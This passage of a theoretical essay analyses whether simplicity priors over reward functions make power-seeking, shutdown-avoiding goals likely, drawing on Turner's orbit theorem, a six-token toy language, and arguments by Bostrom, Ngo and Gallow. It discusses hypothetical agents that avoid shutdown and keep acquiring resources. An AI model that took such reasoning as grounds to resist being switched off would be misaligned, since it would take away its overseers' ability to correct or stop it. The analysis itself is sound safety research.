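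Weighting goals by program length can reduce this effect. A goal that rewards both colours alike might keep its 1-bit program, while the new goals that reward only red or only green get programs of 4 and 5 bits. The probability of waiting then falls from 43% to 39%. The size of the drop depends on the lengths of the new programs, so the result now depends on the choice of programming language instead of the choice of model.

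### The effective number of goals

A single number summarises how many goals really share the probability. If the goals have probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, their effective number is

N_eff = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two agents with independently drawn goals get the same one. If N goals are equally probable, the effective number is N. Political scientists use the same formula to measure how many parties effectively compete in an election.

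For probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the effective number is 7/3, or about 2.3. With one program of each length and 1,000 outcomes reachable by waiting, it is 3.0, and adding more outcomes can never raise it above 3. Counting each goal equally would give 1,001 for the same list. On the register machine for which Calude, Dinneen and Shu counted halting programs in 2002, the effective number of programs is about 1.02.

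The effective number also determines how far a prior's permuted versions tend to differ from one another. Let N be the actual number of goals and f the fraction of them that favour waiting. Across the permuted versions, the probability of waiting has a mean of f, and when N is large its standard deviation is approximately

√( f(1 − f) · (1/N_eff − 1/N) )

The effective number works like the sample size in an opinion poll. If a shop has 1,000 kinds of candy available now and 2,000 other outcomes available after a wait, then f is 2/3. The permuted versions typically deviate from 2/3 by about 1.2 percentage points if the effective number of goals is 1,000, and by about 27 points if it is 3.

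When probability is spread over many goals, nearly all the permuted versions agree with the count, so which one is actual matters little unless the language systematically favours one side. But if three goals hold most of the probability, the versions disagree widely, and we have to find out what those three goals reward.

Even a large effective number doesn't prove that power-seeking is likely. A language could give equally short programs to all 1,000 kinds of candy and very long ones to everything else. The effective number would be close to 1,000, yet the agent would almost certainly take candy at once. Such a language is extremely rare among the permutations, but that is evidence about a particular language only if its designers assigned the programs without regard to what the goals reward.

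### Counting bit strings instead of goals

A defender of counting can reply that the universal prior also comes from counting equally, but it counts random bit strings instead of goals. Of the eight three-bit strings in the candy example, four start with 0 and produce the goal with the 1-bit program, two start with 10 and produce the goal with the 2-bit program, and one, 110, produces the goal with the 3-bit program. The last string, 111, produces no goal. Dividing each count by the seven strings that produce a goal gives the same probabilities as before, 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

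The same holds for longer programs and strings. A short program gets more strings because it leaves more of their bits free. So the preference for simplicity follows from treating all strings alike, once we fix a machine and discard the inputs that produce nothing.

This reply again gives "most" a definite meaning, which is most of the random inputs that yield a goal. We also have a good reason to count strings instead of the functions they compute. Suppose a source has produced twenty zeros and we count every possible continuation equally. Half of the continuations have a 1 as the next digit, and half still would after a million zeros, so we could never learn from a pattern. If we count programs, the short ones that keep printing zeros make up a large share of the strings, so another zero becomes probable.

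Counting strings does not restore the theorem's conclusion, however, because swapping candy with chocolate matches goals one to one but not the strings that produce them. If the candy goal has the 1-bit program, four strings produce it, and only three produce a goal that favours waiting. At least one candy string is then left without a partner, so the step that kept the candy goals from being a majority fails.

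Counting the strings also doesn't determine what they mean. If the language assigns 0 to the hug instead of the candy, the same eight strings give waiting a probability of 5/7 or 6/7, depending on which of the other two programs belongs to candy. We can treat the strings alike in any of these languages, so doing so gives no reason to prefer one language over another. To know whether most strings favour waiting, we have to read the list of programs or find a way to turn every candy program into a waiting program that is not much longer.

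## What share of power-seeking goals can be proved without knowing the shortest ones?

Alexander Turner found such a conversion in 2021. It guarantees power-seeking goals a minimum probability in any environment that meets the conditions of the orbit theorem. This minimum is far below one half, and its exact value depends on the reference machine.

### Putting a swap in front of a program

A strict goal is a halting goal if it favours shutdown and a power-seeking goal if it favours staying on. Let p be a program for a halting goal, and let φ be a swap of states that turns every halting goal into a power-seeking one. Adding a fixed piece of code and the shortest program for φ to the front of p gives a longer program that swaps the states and then computes rewards as p does, so it is a program for a power-seeking goal. If the fixed code takes c bits and the program for φ takes K(φ) bits, the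 new program has 2^(−(K(φ) + c)) times the weight of p.

This works for all halting programs at once. Two different halting programs never produce the same new program, because they still differ after the shared opening. Adding up the weights therefore gives

m(power-seeking goals) ≥ 2^(−(K(φ) + c)) · m(halting goals)

If the swap and the fixed code together take 15 bits, power-seeking goals have at least 1/32,768 of the weight of halting goals. Their share of all strict goals is then at least 1 in 32,769, or about 0.003%. Turner explained that this proven minimum is far below one half because some universal machines make halting goals particularly easy to express.

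### What the swap costs

Turner argued that K(φ) is small because a program can find the swap by brute force, checking every permutation of the states against the theorem's conditions. The search code is the same for every environment, so the constant in Turner's first version of the result did not depend on the environment.

He later corrected this. The search needs the environment as input, and the description of that input counts towards the length of the program. Otherwise every string would have a very short program, because a program that copies its input can output any string it is given. So the exponent grows with the length of the environment's description. One critic put it at well over 100 bits even for a very simple environment, which makes the guaranteed fraction smaller than 10^(−30). An environment with 1,000 states, two actions in each, and no pattern in where the actions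 lead takes about 20,000 bits to describe.

Brute force is the general method, but many environments have swaps that are much easier to describe. Turner and colleagues note that reinforcement learning environments tend to be spatially regular. In their example, a robot can move among three similar rooms, and its state consists of a room number and a position in the room. The rule "exchange rooms 1 and 2" swaps every position in one room with its counterpart in the other, and the rule is just as short when each room has a million positions.

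Another way to avoid the extra bits is to let programs read a description of the environment without adding to their length. In *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, Vitányi (2012) gives the machine an extra tape that holds a string y. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x with y on that tape. Vitányi proves that the coding theorem still holds for the matching prior, in which coin tosses supply the program and y is already on the extra tape. (It fails for the textbook definition of conditional probability, which divides the joint probability of x and y by the probability of y.) With the environment on the extra tape, the search adds the same number of bits in every environment, and Turner's original constant is correct. This prior suits a reward function written by someone who has a description of the environment, but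 it is harder to justify for a goal that an agent had before it encountered the environment.

For plain shutdown, the swap is unnecessary. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses a sign reversal to show that we cannot infer what a person wants by favouring simple explanations. It considers explanations of a person's behaviour that consist of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. Reversing the sign of every reward and adapting the planner to match produces a new explanation that fits the same behaviour and has a similar complexity, but ascribes the opposite wishes to the person.

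Sign reversal also works on halting goals. If shutdown leads to a single outcome and a goal ranks that outcome strictly above all the others, the reversed goal ranks it strictly below them, so the agent should stay on. The code for reversing signs has a fixed length and makes no reference to the environment. The inequality therefore holds with a constant that depends only on the machine, however complicated the environment is. (If shutdown can end in two different states, reversal may fail, because a goal can rank one of them first and the other last.)

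This shortcut also shows that the guarantee has little to do with power, because the argument works the same way whether staying on leads to one outcome or a million. Turner noted something similar about his own proof, which needs only one suitable permutation and assumes nothing about how many more options the power-seeking action offers.

### Adding up many permutations

Turner thought his bound was loose, probably by several orders of magnitude. The proof counts only power-seeking programs that permute a halting goal, but other programs specify power-seeking goals directly. With 20 states there are also about 2.4 × 10^18 permutations, and for any given goal, at least half of them produce a goal for which power-seeking is at least as good as the alternative. Turner found it implausible that all of these are complicated.

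The weights of many permutations do add up, but only to a point. Programs for permutations are prefix-free like all others, so their weights also sum to at most one, a limit known as Kraft's inequality. If Φ is the set of permutations that turn every halting goal into a power-seeking one, then

m(power-seeking goals) ≥ 2^(−c) · [Σ 2^(−K(φ)), summed over all φ in Φ] · m(halting goals)

The sum in brackets is less than one, because the permutation that leaves everything in place also has a program and does not belong to Φ. Even in the best case, the lower bound that the added permutations prove for the weight of power-seeking goals is somewhat below the weight of halting goals. The same limit applies if a different set of permutations works for each goal. Having many permutations doesn't help, because an average permutation of 20 states takes at least 61 bits to specify, which divides its weight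 in the sum by at least 2^61, or about 2.3 × 10^18.

Turner may still be right about the orders of magnitude. Suppose 10 of the 15 bits are for the swap and 5 are for the fixed code. Adding more permutations could then raise the guaranteed ratio from 1/32,768 to almost 1/32, but no further, a gain of three orders of magnitude.

Rohin Shah ran into this limit in a discussion of one of Turner's later essays. He had suggested that under a Kolmogorov prior, every goal that does not seek power has N counterparts that do, each only slightly more complex. A reader objected that if it takes n bits to specify the permutation that produces a counterpart, the counterpart's probability falls by a factor of 2^n, so the N counterparts together outweigh the original only if n is smaller than log₂ N. But N different permutations can't all have descriptions that short. Shah granted this and added a term of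 order log N to the extra complexity. He now concluded that power-seeking is at worst a little less probable than its opposite, and that its true probability is probably higher than this bound. The reader then pointed out that the program must also contain the environment, and Shah withdrew the original claim.

Proving that a majority of goals are power-seeking requires some further fact about the machine, for example that nearly all its inputs begin with an instruction to shuffle the states at random before computing any rewards. In that case, the prior assigns almost equal probability to the members of each orbit.

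### The part of the prior that counts goals equally

Dominance provides a second floor, and it does not start from halting goals at all. Suppose that the environment has n states and each reward is a whole number written in b bits, so there are 2^(nb) reward functions. A program can specify any of them by brute force: it gives n and b and then lists the rewards one after another. Such a program takes K(n,b) bits for the two numbers, c bits for the code that reads the list (a different constant from the one above) and nb bits for the list itself. For any set A of reward functions, adding up these programs gives

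m(A) ≥ 2^(−(K(n,b) + c)) · (number of functions in A) / 2^(nb)

The last factor is A's share when all reward functions have equal weight. So a fixed part of the universal prior gives equal weight to all reward functions, whatever the shortest programs are.

Vitányi's proof of dominance makes this division into parts explicit. He lists all the distributions that a program can approximate from below and mixes them, giving each distribution P a weight of about 2^(−K(P)). The mixture is a universal prior, and the equal count is one of the distributions in it.

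In the five-state environment with the hall and the corridor, with 8-bit rewards, going on is strictly better under 66.5% of the reward functions, halting is strictly better under 33.1%, and the two tie under 0.4%. A standard code in Grünwald and Vitányi takes about log₂ x + 2 log₂ log₂ x + 1 bits to write a number x, or about 13 bits for the numbers 5 and 8 together. If the program code that reads the list takes another 15 bits, the equal count makes up at least 2^(−28) of the prior, or about 1 part in 268 million. Power-seeking goals then have at least 66.5% of that probability, or about 2.5 billionths. Rescaling the prior to strict goals cannot lower this bound, because it divides by a total of at most one.

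By the same argument, halting goals have a probability of at least 0.0000000012. So on a machine with these code lengths, the probability of power-seeking provably lies between 0.0000000025 and 0.9999999988.

In a larger environment this floor usually gets lower. Going from 5 states to 1,000 adds about 12 bits to the description of n, which cuts the floor by a factor of about 4,000. A larger share in the equal count can't make up for that. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises the possibility that only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once, which would leave a share of 99.9999%. Raising the share from two thirds to 99.9999% multiplies the floor by only 1.5. If n and b are on Vitányi's extra tape, they add nothing to the description's length, and the floor no longer falls as the environment grows, though it still cannot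 exceed 2^(−c).

The second lower bound is still much higher than the one from a brute-force search for a swap. For 1,000 states and 8-bit rewards, it is about 2^(−40), or one in a trillion, while a search that has to include a 20,000-bit description of the environment guarantees only a factor of 2^(−20,000). The program for the second bound needs only the size of the environment, because the list of rewards doesn't depend on where the actions lead.

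In the Pac-Man case, the equal count would give halting goals only a tiny lower bound on their probability, one millionth of an already small number. But the goal that gives 1 to a "game over" state and 0 to every other state has a short program, so, like the candy goal, it keeps its weight however many competing goals there are. This gives halting goals a second lower bound. Power-seeking goals with short programs get one in the same way. A 25-bit program for a power-seeking goal, for example, gives a better bound than the 2^(−28) above, without a theorem.

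### Floors on different machines

No positive lower bound on the share of power-seeking goals holds for every universal machine. The forum post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* reaches this result while trying to calculate the probability of catastrophe from AI training. In its model, training produces an agent with some value function that passes a test, and some of the functions that pass would be catastrophic. If at least one catastrophic function and one harmless function pass, the choice of machine can make the probability of catastrophe under a simplicity prior as close to 1 or to 0 as one likes. The post concludes that one would have to pick a machine that reflects the actual training process, and that this is difficult.

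Suppose a halting goal has the one-bit program and every other program starts with 20 zeros. Power-seeking goals then have at most about 1/524,000 of the probability. This construction resembles Hibbard's universal machine, but it favours a goal instead of an environment.

That is well below the 1 in 32,769 from the 15-bit example. The two figures are consistent because on this machine the fixed code in front of a swapped program must start with 20 zeros, so the swap adds at least 20 bits rather than 15. The constant c includes any bias built into the machine, so a floor has a numerical value only after someone has chosen a machine and measured c on it.

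### Possibility and likelihood

Turner wanted to rule out the hope that only a contorted procedure would select a power-seeking goal, which would make reasonably simple ways of specifying rewards safe. His bound does so. Suppose that the swap adds 15 bits to a program and that a designer accepts every goal with a program of up to 65 bits. If any halting goal has a program of 50 bits or fewer, the designer also accepts a power-seeking goal. A limit on complexity can admit halting goals and exclude power-seeking ones only if it is less than 15 bits above the length of the shortest program for a halting goal.

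A small floor can also matter when there are many agents or the stakes are high. If 100,000 agents draw their goals independently from a prior that gives power-seeking goals exactly the minimum share of 1 in 32,769, the chance that at least one of them seeks power is about 95%. If one power-seeking agent would do a billion dollars of damage, a single draw has an expected cost of at least $30,000. Both figures are lower limits, because the true probability of a power-seeking goal may be much higher. With the dominance floor of 2.5 billionths, the minimum expected cost of one draw drops to $2.50.

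For a single agent, however, a floor gives almost no information about what is likely. A minimum share of 0.003% is compatible with an actual share of 0.01% or 99%. Turner saw the bound as reasonable formal evidence that simplicity priors have malign incentives (he has since disowned the essay's speculation about AI but stands by its mathematics). But the equal count gives halting goals a floor by the same argument, and nobody would call that evidence of benign incentives, because both floors exist whether power-seeking or halting goals have most of the probability.

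Turner had another reason for concern. If the bound is nearly tight, almost all the strict weight is on halting goals, and exchanging the states moves that weight to power-seeking goals. At 15 bits, the swapped prior gives power-seeking a probability of at least 32,768/32,769. Turner suggested that one can often, though not always, think of the permutation as a mistake in specifying the reward. If so, one particular error would take a designer from simple goals that are nearly all safe to goals that are nearly all unsafe. How much this matters depends on how likely that error is, which can't be worked out from the orbit theorem or the prior.

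### The simplest intended goal

One reader of Turner's proof tried to derive a likelihood from it by comparing power-seeking goals with the goals designers want. Intended goals are presumably complicated. Suppose the simplest function is at least 20 bits shorter than the simplest intended goal, and a swap adds 15 bits. Then some power-seeking goal should be at least 5 bits shorter than any intended goal, which makes it about 32 times as probable.

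Turner liked the idea but was not sure it worked. The simplest reward function is probably a constant, which gives every state the same reward. Every action is then optimal, and permuting the states changes nothing, so the swap produces no power-seeking goal. Other very simple functions, such as the one that rewards only the hall in the five-state environment, probably leave the agent indifferent too.

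As the reader saw, the argument has to start from the simplest function that does not leave the agent indifferent, and starting there repairs it. If the shortest strict goal is a power-seeking goal, no swap is necessary. If it is a halting goal, a swap turns it into a power-seeking one by adding 15 bits. In both cases, some power-seeking goal is at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest intended goal, provided that the simplest intended goal is still at least 20 bits longer than the shortest strict goal.

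But the result compares only two individual goals, and whole classes of goals can compare quite differently. If 1,000 intended goals all had programs of that minimum length, they would together outweigh the one shorter power-seeking goal by about 31 to 1. Intended goals and power-seeking goals also overlap, because an agent with the intended goal may need to stay on to achieve it. Turner noted that it takes further work to get from power-seeking to misaligned power-seeking.

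A halting goal can also be shorter than the simplest intended goal. If the shortest strict goal ranks room A above all other final states, swapping A with the shutdown state produces such a halting goal, again by adding about 15 bits. A large gap in length between simple and intended goals is therefore a reason to expect that an agent with a randomly drawn goal won't have the intended one, but not that it will avoid shutdown. Whether the agent tends to avoid shutdown depends on what the shortest strict goals reward.

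## Which reward programs are shortest in a given environment, and do they seek power?

For a small environment and a small programming language, we can list the shortest reward programs by hand. Our example environment has four final states, numbered 0 to 3. The agent can shut down, which takes it to state 0, or it can continue and then choose between states 1, 2 and 3. It stays permanently in whichever final state it reaches, and only the reward of that state counts. Continuing is the power-seeking action.

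### A language with six tokens

In this language a goal is an expression that gives a number for each state. It uses six tokens: `0`, `1`, `s` (the number of the state), `−` (reverse the sign of the next expression), `=` (1 if the next two expressions are equal, otherwise 0) and `+` (add the next two expressions). Operators come before the expressions they apply to (prefix notation), so `+ 1 s` means s + 1, and `= 1 s` gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The language is prefix-free.

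We draw a goal from the prior by picking tokens at random, each with probability 1/6, until the expression is complete. An expression of k tokens therefore has weight 6^(−k), and each token contributes about 2.6 bits. Each token fills one gap in the expression and creates 5/6 of a new gap on average, so a random expression eventually ends, and the weights of all expressions sum to one.

There are 27 expressions of up to three tokens, and together they have 147/216 of the weight, or 68%:

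| Expressions | Reward in states 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total weight (in 216ths) | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0`, `1` | constant | 72 | all tie |
| `− 0`, `− 1` | constant | 12 | all tie |
| `− − 0`, `− − 1`, `= 0 0`, `= 0 1`, `= 1 0`, `= 1 1`, `= s s`, `+ 0 0`, `+ 0 1`, `+ 1 0`, `+ 1 1` | constant | 11 | all tie |
| `s` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 36 | 3 |
| `− s` | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 6 | 0 |
| `− − s`, `+ 0 s`, `+ s 0` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
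| `+ 1 s`, `+ s 1` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| `+ s s` | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 3 |
| `= 0 s`, `= s 0` | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `= 1 s`, `= s 1` | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

Constant goals, which leave the agent indifferent, have 95/216 of the weight. Goals that favour continuing have 44/216, and goals that favour shutdown have 8/216. Among strict goals, which favour one option over the other, those that favour continuing have 44/52 of the weight, or 85%. Counting the four final states equally would give 75%, because three of them are reached by continuing. But the program `s` alone supplies 36/52 of the strict weight, or 69%.

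### Renumbering the states

If shutdown is instead numbered 3 and the other final states are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the agent has the same options as before, and the equal count is still 75%. But `s` and all the other expressions in the table that grow with the state's number now give shutdown the highest reward, so the share for continuing falls to 10/52, or 19%.

Continuing gets 96% if shutdown is state 1. It gets 100% if shutdown is state 2, because no expression of up to three tokens ranks state 2 first. The shortest that does, `= s + 1 1`, has five tokens. As in the candy example, the average over all numberings matches the equal count, which is 75% here.

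Most of the difference between 85% and 19% comes from one program, `s`. Without it, continuing gets 50% when shutdown is state 0 and 63% when shutdown is state 3, so the numbering that had the lower percentage now has the higher one.

Longer expressions change the result less. Adding all 384 expressions of four or five tokens moves the share for continuing from 85% to 80% in the first numbering and from 19% to 25% in the second. Expressions of more than five tokens have 23% of the total weight. Even if all of them were strict and favoured shutdown, the share for continuing would be 44% in the first numbering. If all of them favoured continuing, its share would be 59% in the second.

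This language has no loops, so it is not universal. Reserving a thousandth of the weight for the programs of a universal machine would make it universal and change these shares by less than one percentage point.

The order of the states also matters in large environments and on universal machines. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) studies algorithms that search a list of points for the highest value of an unknown function. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no search method beats any other on average if all rearrangements of a function's values are equally probable. These rearrangements form an orbit, in the orbit theorem's sense. Everitt and colleagues prove that the universal prior assigns them unequal probabilities once the list is long enough.

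Their proof compares functions that give 1 to a single point and 0 to all others. A short program can compute the function that gives 1 to the first point on the list, and the program's length does not depend on the length of the list. But a list of N points has N such functions, and at least one of them needs a program of more than log₂ N − 1 bits, which is about 19 bits for a million points. If the program for the first point takes 9 bits, its function has about 1,000 times the weight of the 19-bit function, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine.

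A goal that rewards only shutdown therefore has a short program if shutdown comes first in the list of states. Everitt and colleagues also note that in any list of N points, at least half have no description shorter than log₂ N bits. If shutdown is one of those, the goal has no such short program.

Choosing the universal machine by a rule would remove only some of the arbitrariness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the one with the fewest internal states. Such a rule would settle what the tokens mean, but someone would still have to choose how to number the states of the environment.

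### Goals that leave the agent indifferent

The 85% and 19% figures exclude constant goals, which have 65% of the simplicity weight of the 27 expressions and favour neither continuing nor shutdown. If we include them, 30% of the weight favours continuing when shutdown is state 0, and 5% favours shutdown.

Constants remain common among longer expressions. Let q be the probability that a random expression contains no `s`, which makes its reward the same in every state. The expression may be just `0` or `1`, with probability 1/3. It may start with `−`, followed by one expression without `s`, or with `=` or `+`, followed by two of them. So

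q = 1/3 + q/6 + q²/3

and the solution is q = 1/2. (The equation's other solution is 2, which is not a probability.) Exactly half of the total weight belongs to expressions that never refer to the state.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a universal machine whose prior over environments makes every policy optimal for an idealised agent with a limited lifetime. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

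Constants are reasonable to leave out because an agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer one action over another. Researchers who sample random programs in practice make similar exclusions. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built an intelligence test from randomly drawn environments. Each environment was a program in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and gave the agent rewards between −100 and +100. They discarded programs with no instruction to read input or write output, and programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single round.

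Legg and Veness also let the first bit of each program decide whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so that an agent acting at random has an average score of zero as a baseline. In the six-token language, the same bit would give `s` and its reverse equal weight. Continuing would then get 51% of the strict weight if shutdown is state 0 and 52% if it is state 3, so the sign bit would almost erase the effect of swapping the two numbers.

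Leaving out constants also matters because small changes to the environment can turn them into strict goals. Suppose the agent reaches shutdown one step sooner than any other final state, receives no reward on the way, and discounts later rewards very slightly. A constant reward of 1 then favours shutdown because the rewards start sooner, while a constant reward of −1 favours continuing because that delays the negative rewards. The language has a token for 1 but needs two tokens for −1, so most of the new strict goals favour shutdown.

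Suppose instead that the agent does not discount, but that shutdown always gets a reward of 0, whatever the reward program would assign to it. This is a natural choice if we think of an agent as receiving rewards only while it is running. A constant reward of 1 then favours continuing, as do most of the other goals.

The following table gives the share of strict weight that favours continuing, for expressions of up to three tokens. Each row makes a single change to the original set-up:

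| Change | Shutdown is state 0 | Shutdown is state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 19% |
| No program `s` | 50% | 63% |
| Random sign in front of every program | 51% | 52% |
| Slight discounting, with shutdown one step sooner | 50% | 16% |
| Shutdown always pays 0 | 88% | 94% |

In the last row, continuing is favoured under both numberings. This gives some support to the view that simple goals favour survival, but the result depends heavily on the conventions that shutdown gives no reward and that positive rewards are shorter to write than negative ones. If every program is also given a random sign, continuing falls to 51% when shutdown is state 0 and to 66% when it is state 3. The second figure is higher because the reverse of `s` then gives a reward of 0 in state 0, the same as shutdown, so the agent is indifferent.

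### Goals that ask for as much as possible

The shortest strict goal in the six-token language is to maximize a quantity. Some researchers expect the simplest goals in general to have this form.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines artificial agents whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely, or to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe they can affect. He thinks it would be easier to build an agent with such a goal than one with human-like values. He also describes how an existing agent's goals could become simpler. The agent has a reason to drop part of its goal if storing or processing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

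None of these goals includes survival, but Bostrom expects that, under fairly wide conditions, any agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to stay switched on.

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a longer argument for a similar conclusion, though he did not say that he endorsed it. It assumes that more intelligent agents represent the world in more compressed form, and that their goals become compressed too. Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope. A goal is decomposable if its total score is the sum of separate scores for many small parts, so its program needs no code for how the parts affect each other. Broad goals are simpler because limits take extra code. A program for a goal about "this room" has to define what counts as the room, including edge cases, while "everything that light from here can reach" has a sharp boundary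 in physics.

A goal with both properties might be to fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern that means nothing to humans. Ngo compares this to the most extreme form of hedonic utilitarianism, which would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. He says that arguments about which goals are simple are vague and speculative. One reader objected that goals defined on a compressed description of the world are not necessarily simple.

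The six-token language supports Ngo's point that limiting a goal's scope makes its program longer. The goal of reaching any state other than 0, with no preference among the rest, takes at least four tokens, for example `− = 0 s`. That program has 1/216 of the weight of `s`. However, limits on scope do not always add much length. In the robot example from Turner and colleagues, each state already includes a room number, so a program can refer to one room about as easily as to all three.

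A preference for short programs also makes it less likely that an agent will have goals that restrain each other. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Each of these values would make a reward program longer. If short programs have most of the probability, a typical agent may care about only one thing, with nothing to weigh against it. This answers part of Thorstad's objection for agents whose goals come from such a prior, but it does not determine which single thing they care about.

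That gap matters because any quantity can be minimised as well as maximised. In the six-token language, `− s` is only one token longer than `s`. An agent that wants to minimise its electricity use, or its changes to its surroundings, may do best by switching itself off. For open-ended goals to favour survival on the whole, most short names in the language must refer to quantities that grow while the agent is active, and reversing those quantities must add many tokens.

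The view also assumes an environment in which an agent can get more of the quantity by staying on, without too much effort. Bostrom argues that advanced technology would make resources very easy to obtain, since a single self-copying space probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. But he grants that agents without such technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and that an agent may arrive after its rivals have taken everything. He also notes that software can copy itself. An agent whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi may have no reason to avoid being switched off if a copy goes on calculating, so "shutdown" has to mean the end of all its copies.

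The agent has to care about what happens after it could have shut down, but it can value the far future less than the present. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts future resources exponentially would still keep expanding, because it discounts the future downsides of expansion at the same rate.

### Goals that are soon satisfied

The opposite view is that the simplest goals are constant, easy to satisfy or indifferent to survival. Constants have the most weight in the six-token language, and Turner thought that, in general, the simplest reward function is probably a constant.

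In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were randomly selected. He finds some general tendencies, such as leaving less up to chance and preserving one's present desires. But he concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to choose what promotes its own survival or gains it resources. In one of his examples, an agent has only the easily satisfied goal of bringing someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the milk. A critic replied that none of Gallow's models contains an action that resembles gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Gallow also does not draw the random desires from a simplicity prior, so his odds don't directly apply to one.

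Bostrom argues that modest goals don't necessarily lead to modest behaviour. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check makes success only slightly more certain, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks. The agent with the milk could do the same after delivering the bottle.

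This argument applies only if the agent is uncertain whether it has succeeded. In the environments of the orbit theorem, the agent knows the rules and always sees which state it is in. An agent with the goal `= 1 s` that has reached state 1 therefore knows it has succeeded and has nothing to check. The argument also fails if checking has even a small downside that eventually outweighs the benefit. Anyone who expects simple goals to be satisfied quickly must therefore assume either that the agent can be certain of success or that further effort has some downside for it.

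A deadline also reduces the incentive to seek power. If the milk has to arrive within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can affect whether it arrived in time. But a reward program with a deadline has to refer to a clock and specify a time, so it is longer than a program for the same goal without a deadline. A simplicity prior therefore favours Bostrom's side on this point.

Making an agent more impatient doesn't lengthen its reward program, because in a Markov decision process the discount factor is separate from the reward function. Suppose the goal is `+ 1 s` and shutdown is state 0, so that shutdown gives a reward of 1 per step and state 3 gives 4. If the discount factor is 0.9 per step and reaching state 3 takes 14 steps longer than shutting down, the agent prefers to shut down. Under the goal `s`, shutdown gives no reward, so the agent continues at any positive discount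 factor. Impatience makes shutdown more attractive only under goals that give some reward for shutdown or negative reward for staying on.

The language matters just as much to this view. Suppose we add a seventh token, `d`, that equals 1 when the agent is shut down and 0 otherwise. The programs `s` and `d` are equally short, and so are `− s` and `− d`. If shutdown is state 0, `s` and `− d` favour continuing, while `d` and `− s` favour shutdown. Among expressions of up to two tokens, each action then has half of the strict weight, whereas continuing would have 86% without `d`. If shutdown is state 3, adding `d` lowers the share of continuing from 14% to 12.5%.

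Whether to include `d` depends on where the agent's goals come from. Legg and Veness faced a similar choice with environments. They note that a machine resembling the language Lisp favours environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog favours those that are easy to describe with logical rules. They recommend that a complex machine, if one is used at all, resemble the structure of the real world. In a real system, the off switch may be a single variable, which would be a reason to include `d`, or it may be a scattered set of physical events with no short description.

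Already expecting agents to care about shutdown would be a bad reason to include `d`. If we choose tokens according to which goals we think agents will probably have, the prior will only reflect those expectations. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes Occam's razor, which defines simplicity independently and then claims that simpler hypotheses are more likely, from "trivial simplicity", which makes them more likely by definition. The same distinction applies to goals. For instance, Rohin Shah expects explicitly represented utility functions to be simple and therefore to lead to goal-directed behaviour. This prediction has content only if "simple" means something other than "likely to lead to such behaviour".

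## Does simplicity weighting add predictions when goals range over whole histories?

The goals so far have scored states. A goal can also score a whole history, the complete record of what an agent does and observes. For example, an agent may want to have kept every promise it made, and the final state of the world may not show whether it did. A function that gives each history a number is usually called a utility function. Counting all such functions equally gives no prediction of power-seeking, but a simplicity prior could give one.

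### Why any behaviour fits some goal

Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that almost any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility if utility can depend on the whole history. He was responding to the argument that very capable agents must look like maximisers of expected utility. He accepted the theorems behind that argument, the best known of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They show that an agent whose choices obey a few consistency rules acts as if it maximised the average of some utility function.

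Any rule for choosing actions maximises some utility function over whole histories. If an agent gets one point for each step at which it does what the rule prescribes, and none for any other step, following the rule earns the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Even an agent that pays a penny for each swap in an endless cycle of apples, bananas and cherries may prefer histories in which it makes those swaps in that order.

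If histories end at shutdown, the function in this construction must be changed to give no points from the first disobedient step onward. Without this change, disobeying can earn more than obeying. Suppose the rule requires an agent to shut down at the first of ten steps, its only chance to do so. Obeying earns one point, but disobeying once and then following the rule for the other nine steps earns nine.

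### Counting histories equally

Suppose an agent has two keys, 0 and 1, and watches a lamp. If it presses 0 first, it shuts down. The lamp then stays dark permanently, and later key presses are recorded but have no effect. If it presses 1 first, the lamp turns green, and from then on 0 turns the lamp red and 1 turns it green.

Over two steps there are four histories. Here they have randomly chosen utilities:

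| Keys | Lamp | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | dark, dark | 0.31 |
| 0, 1 | dark, dark | 0.84 |
| 1, 0 | green, red | 0.62 |
| 1, 1 | green, green | 0.17 |

This agent shuts down and then presses a dead key. The four numbers can be assigned to the four histories in 24 ways, and the highest goes to a shutdown history in 12 of them. Staying on lets the agent control the lamp, but each first action leaves two possible histories, so neither action has an advantage.

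Pressing one of two keys at each of ten steps gives 1,024 possible histories, 512 for each first key press. If the histories' utilities are independent random draws, each history is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal key presses look like ten coin tosses. Turner described such behaviour as random twitching.

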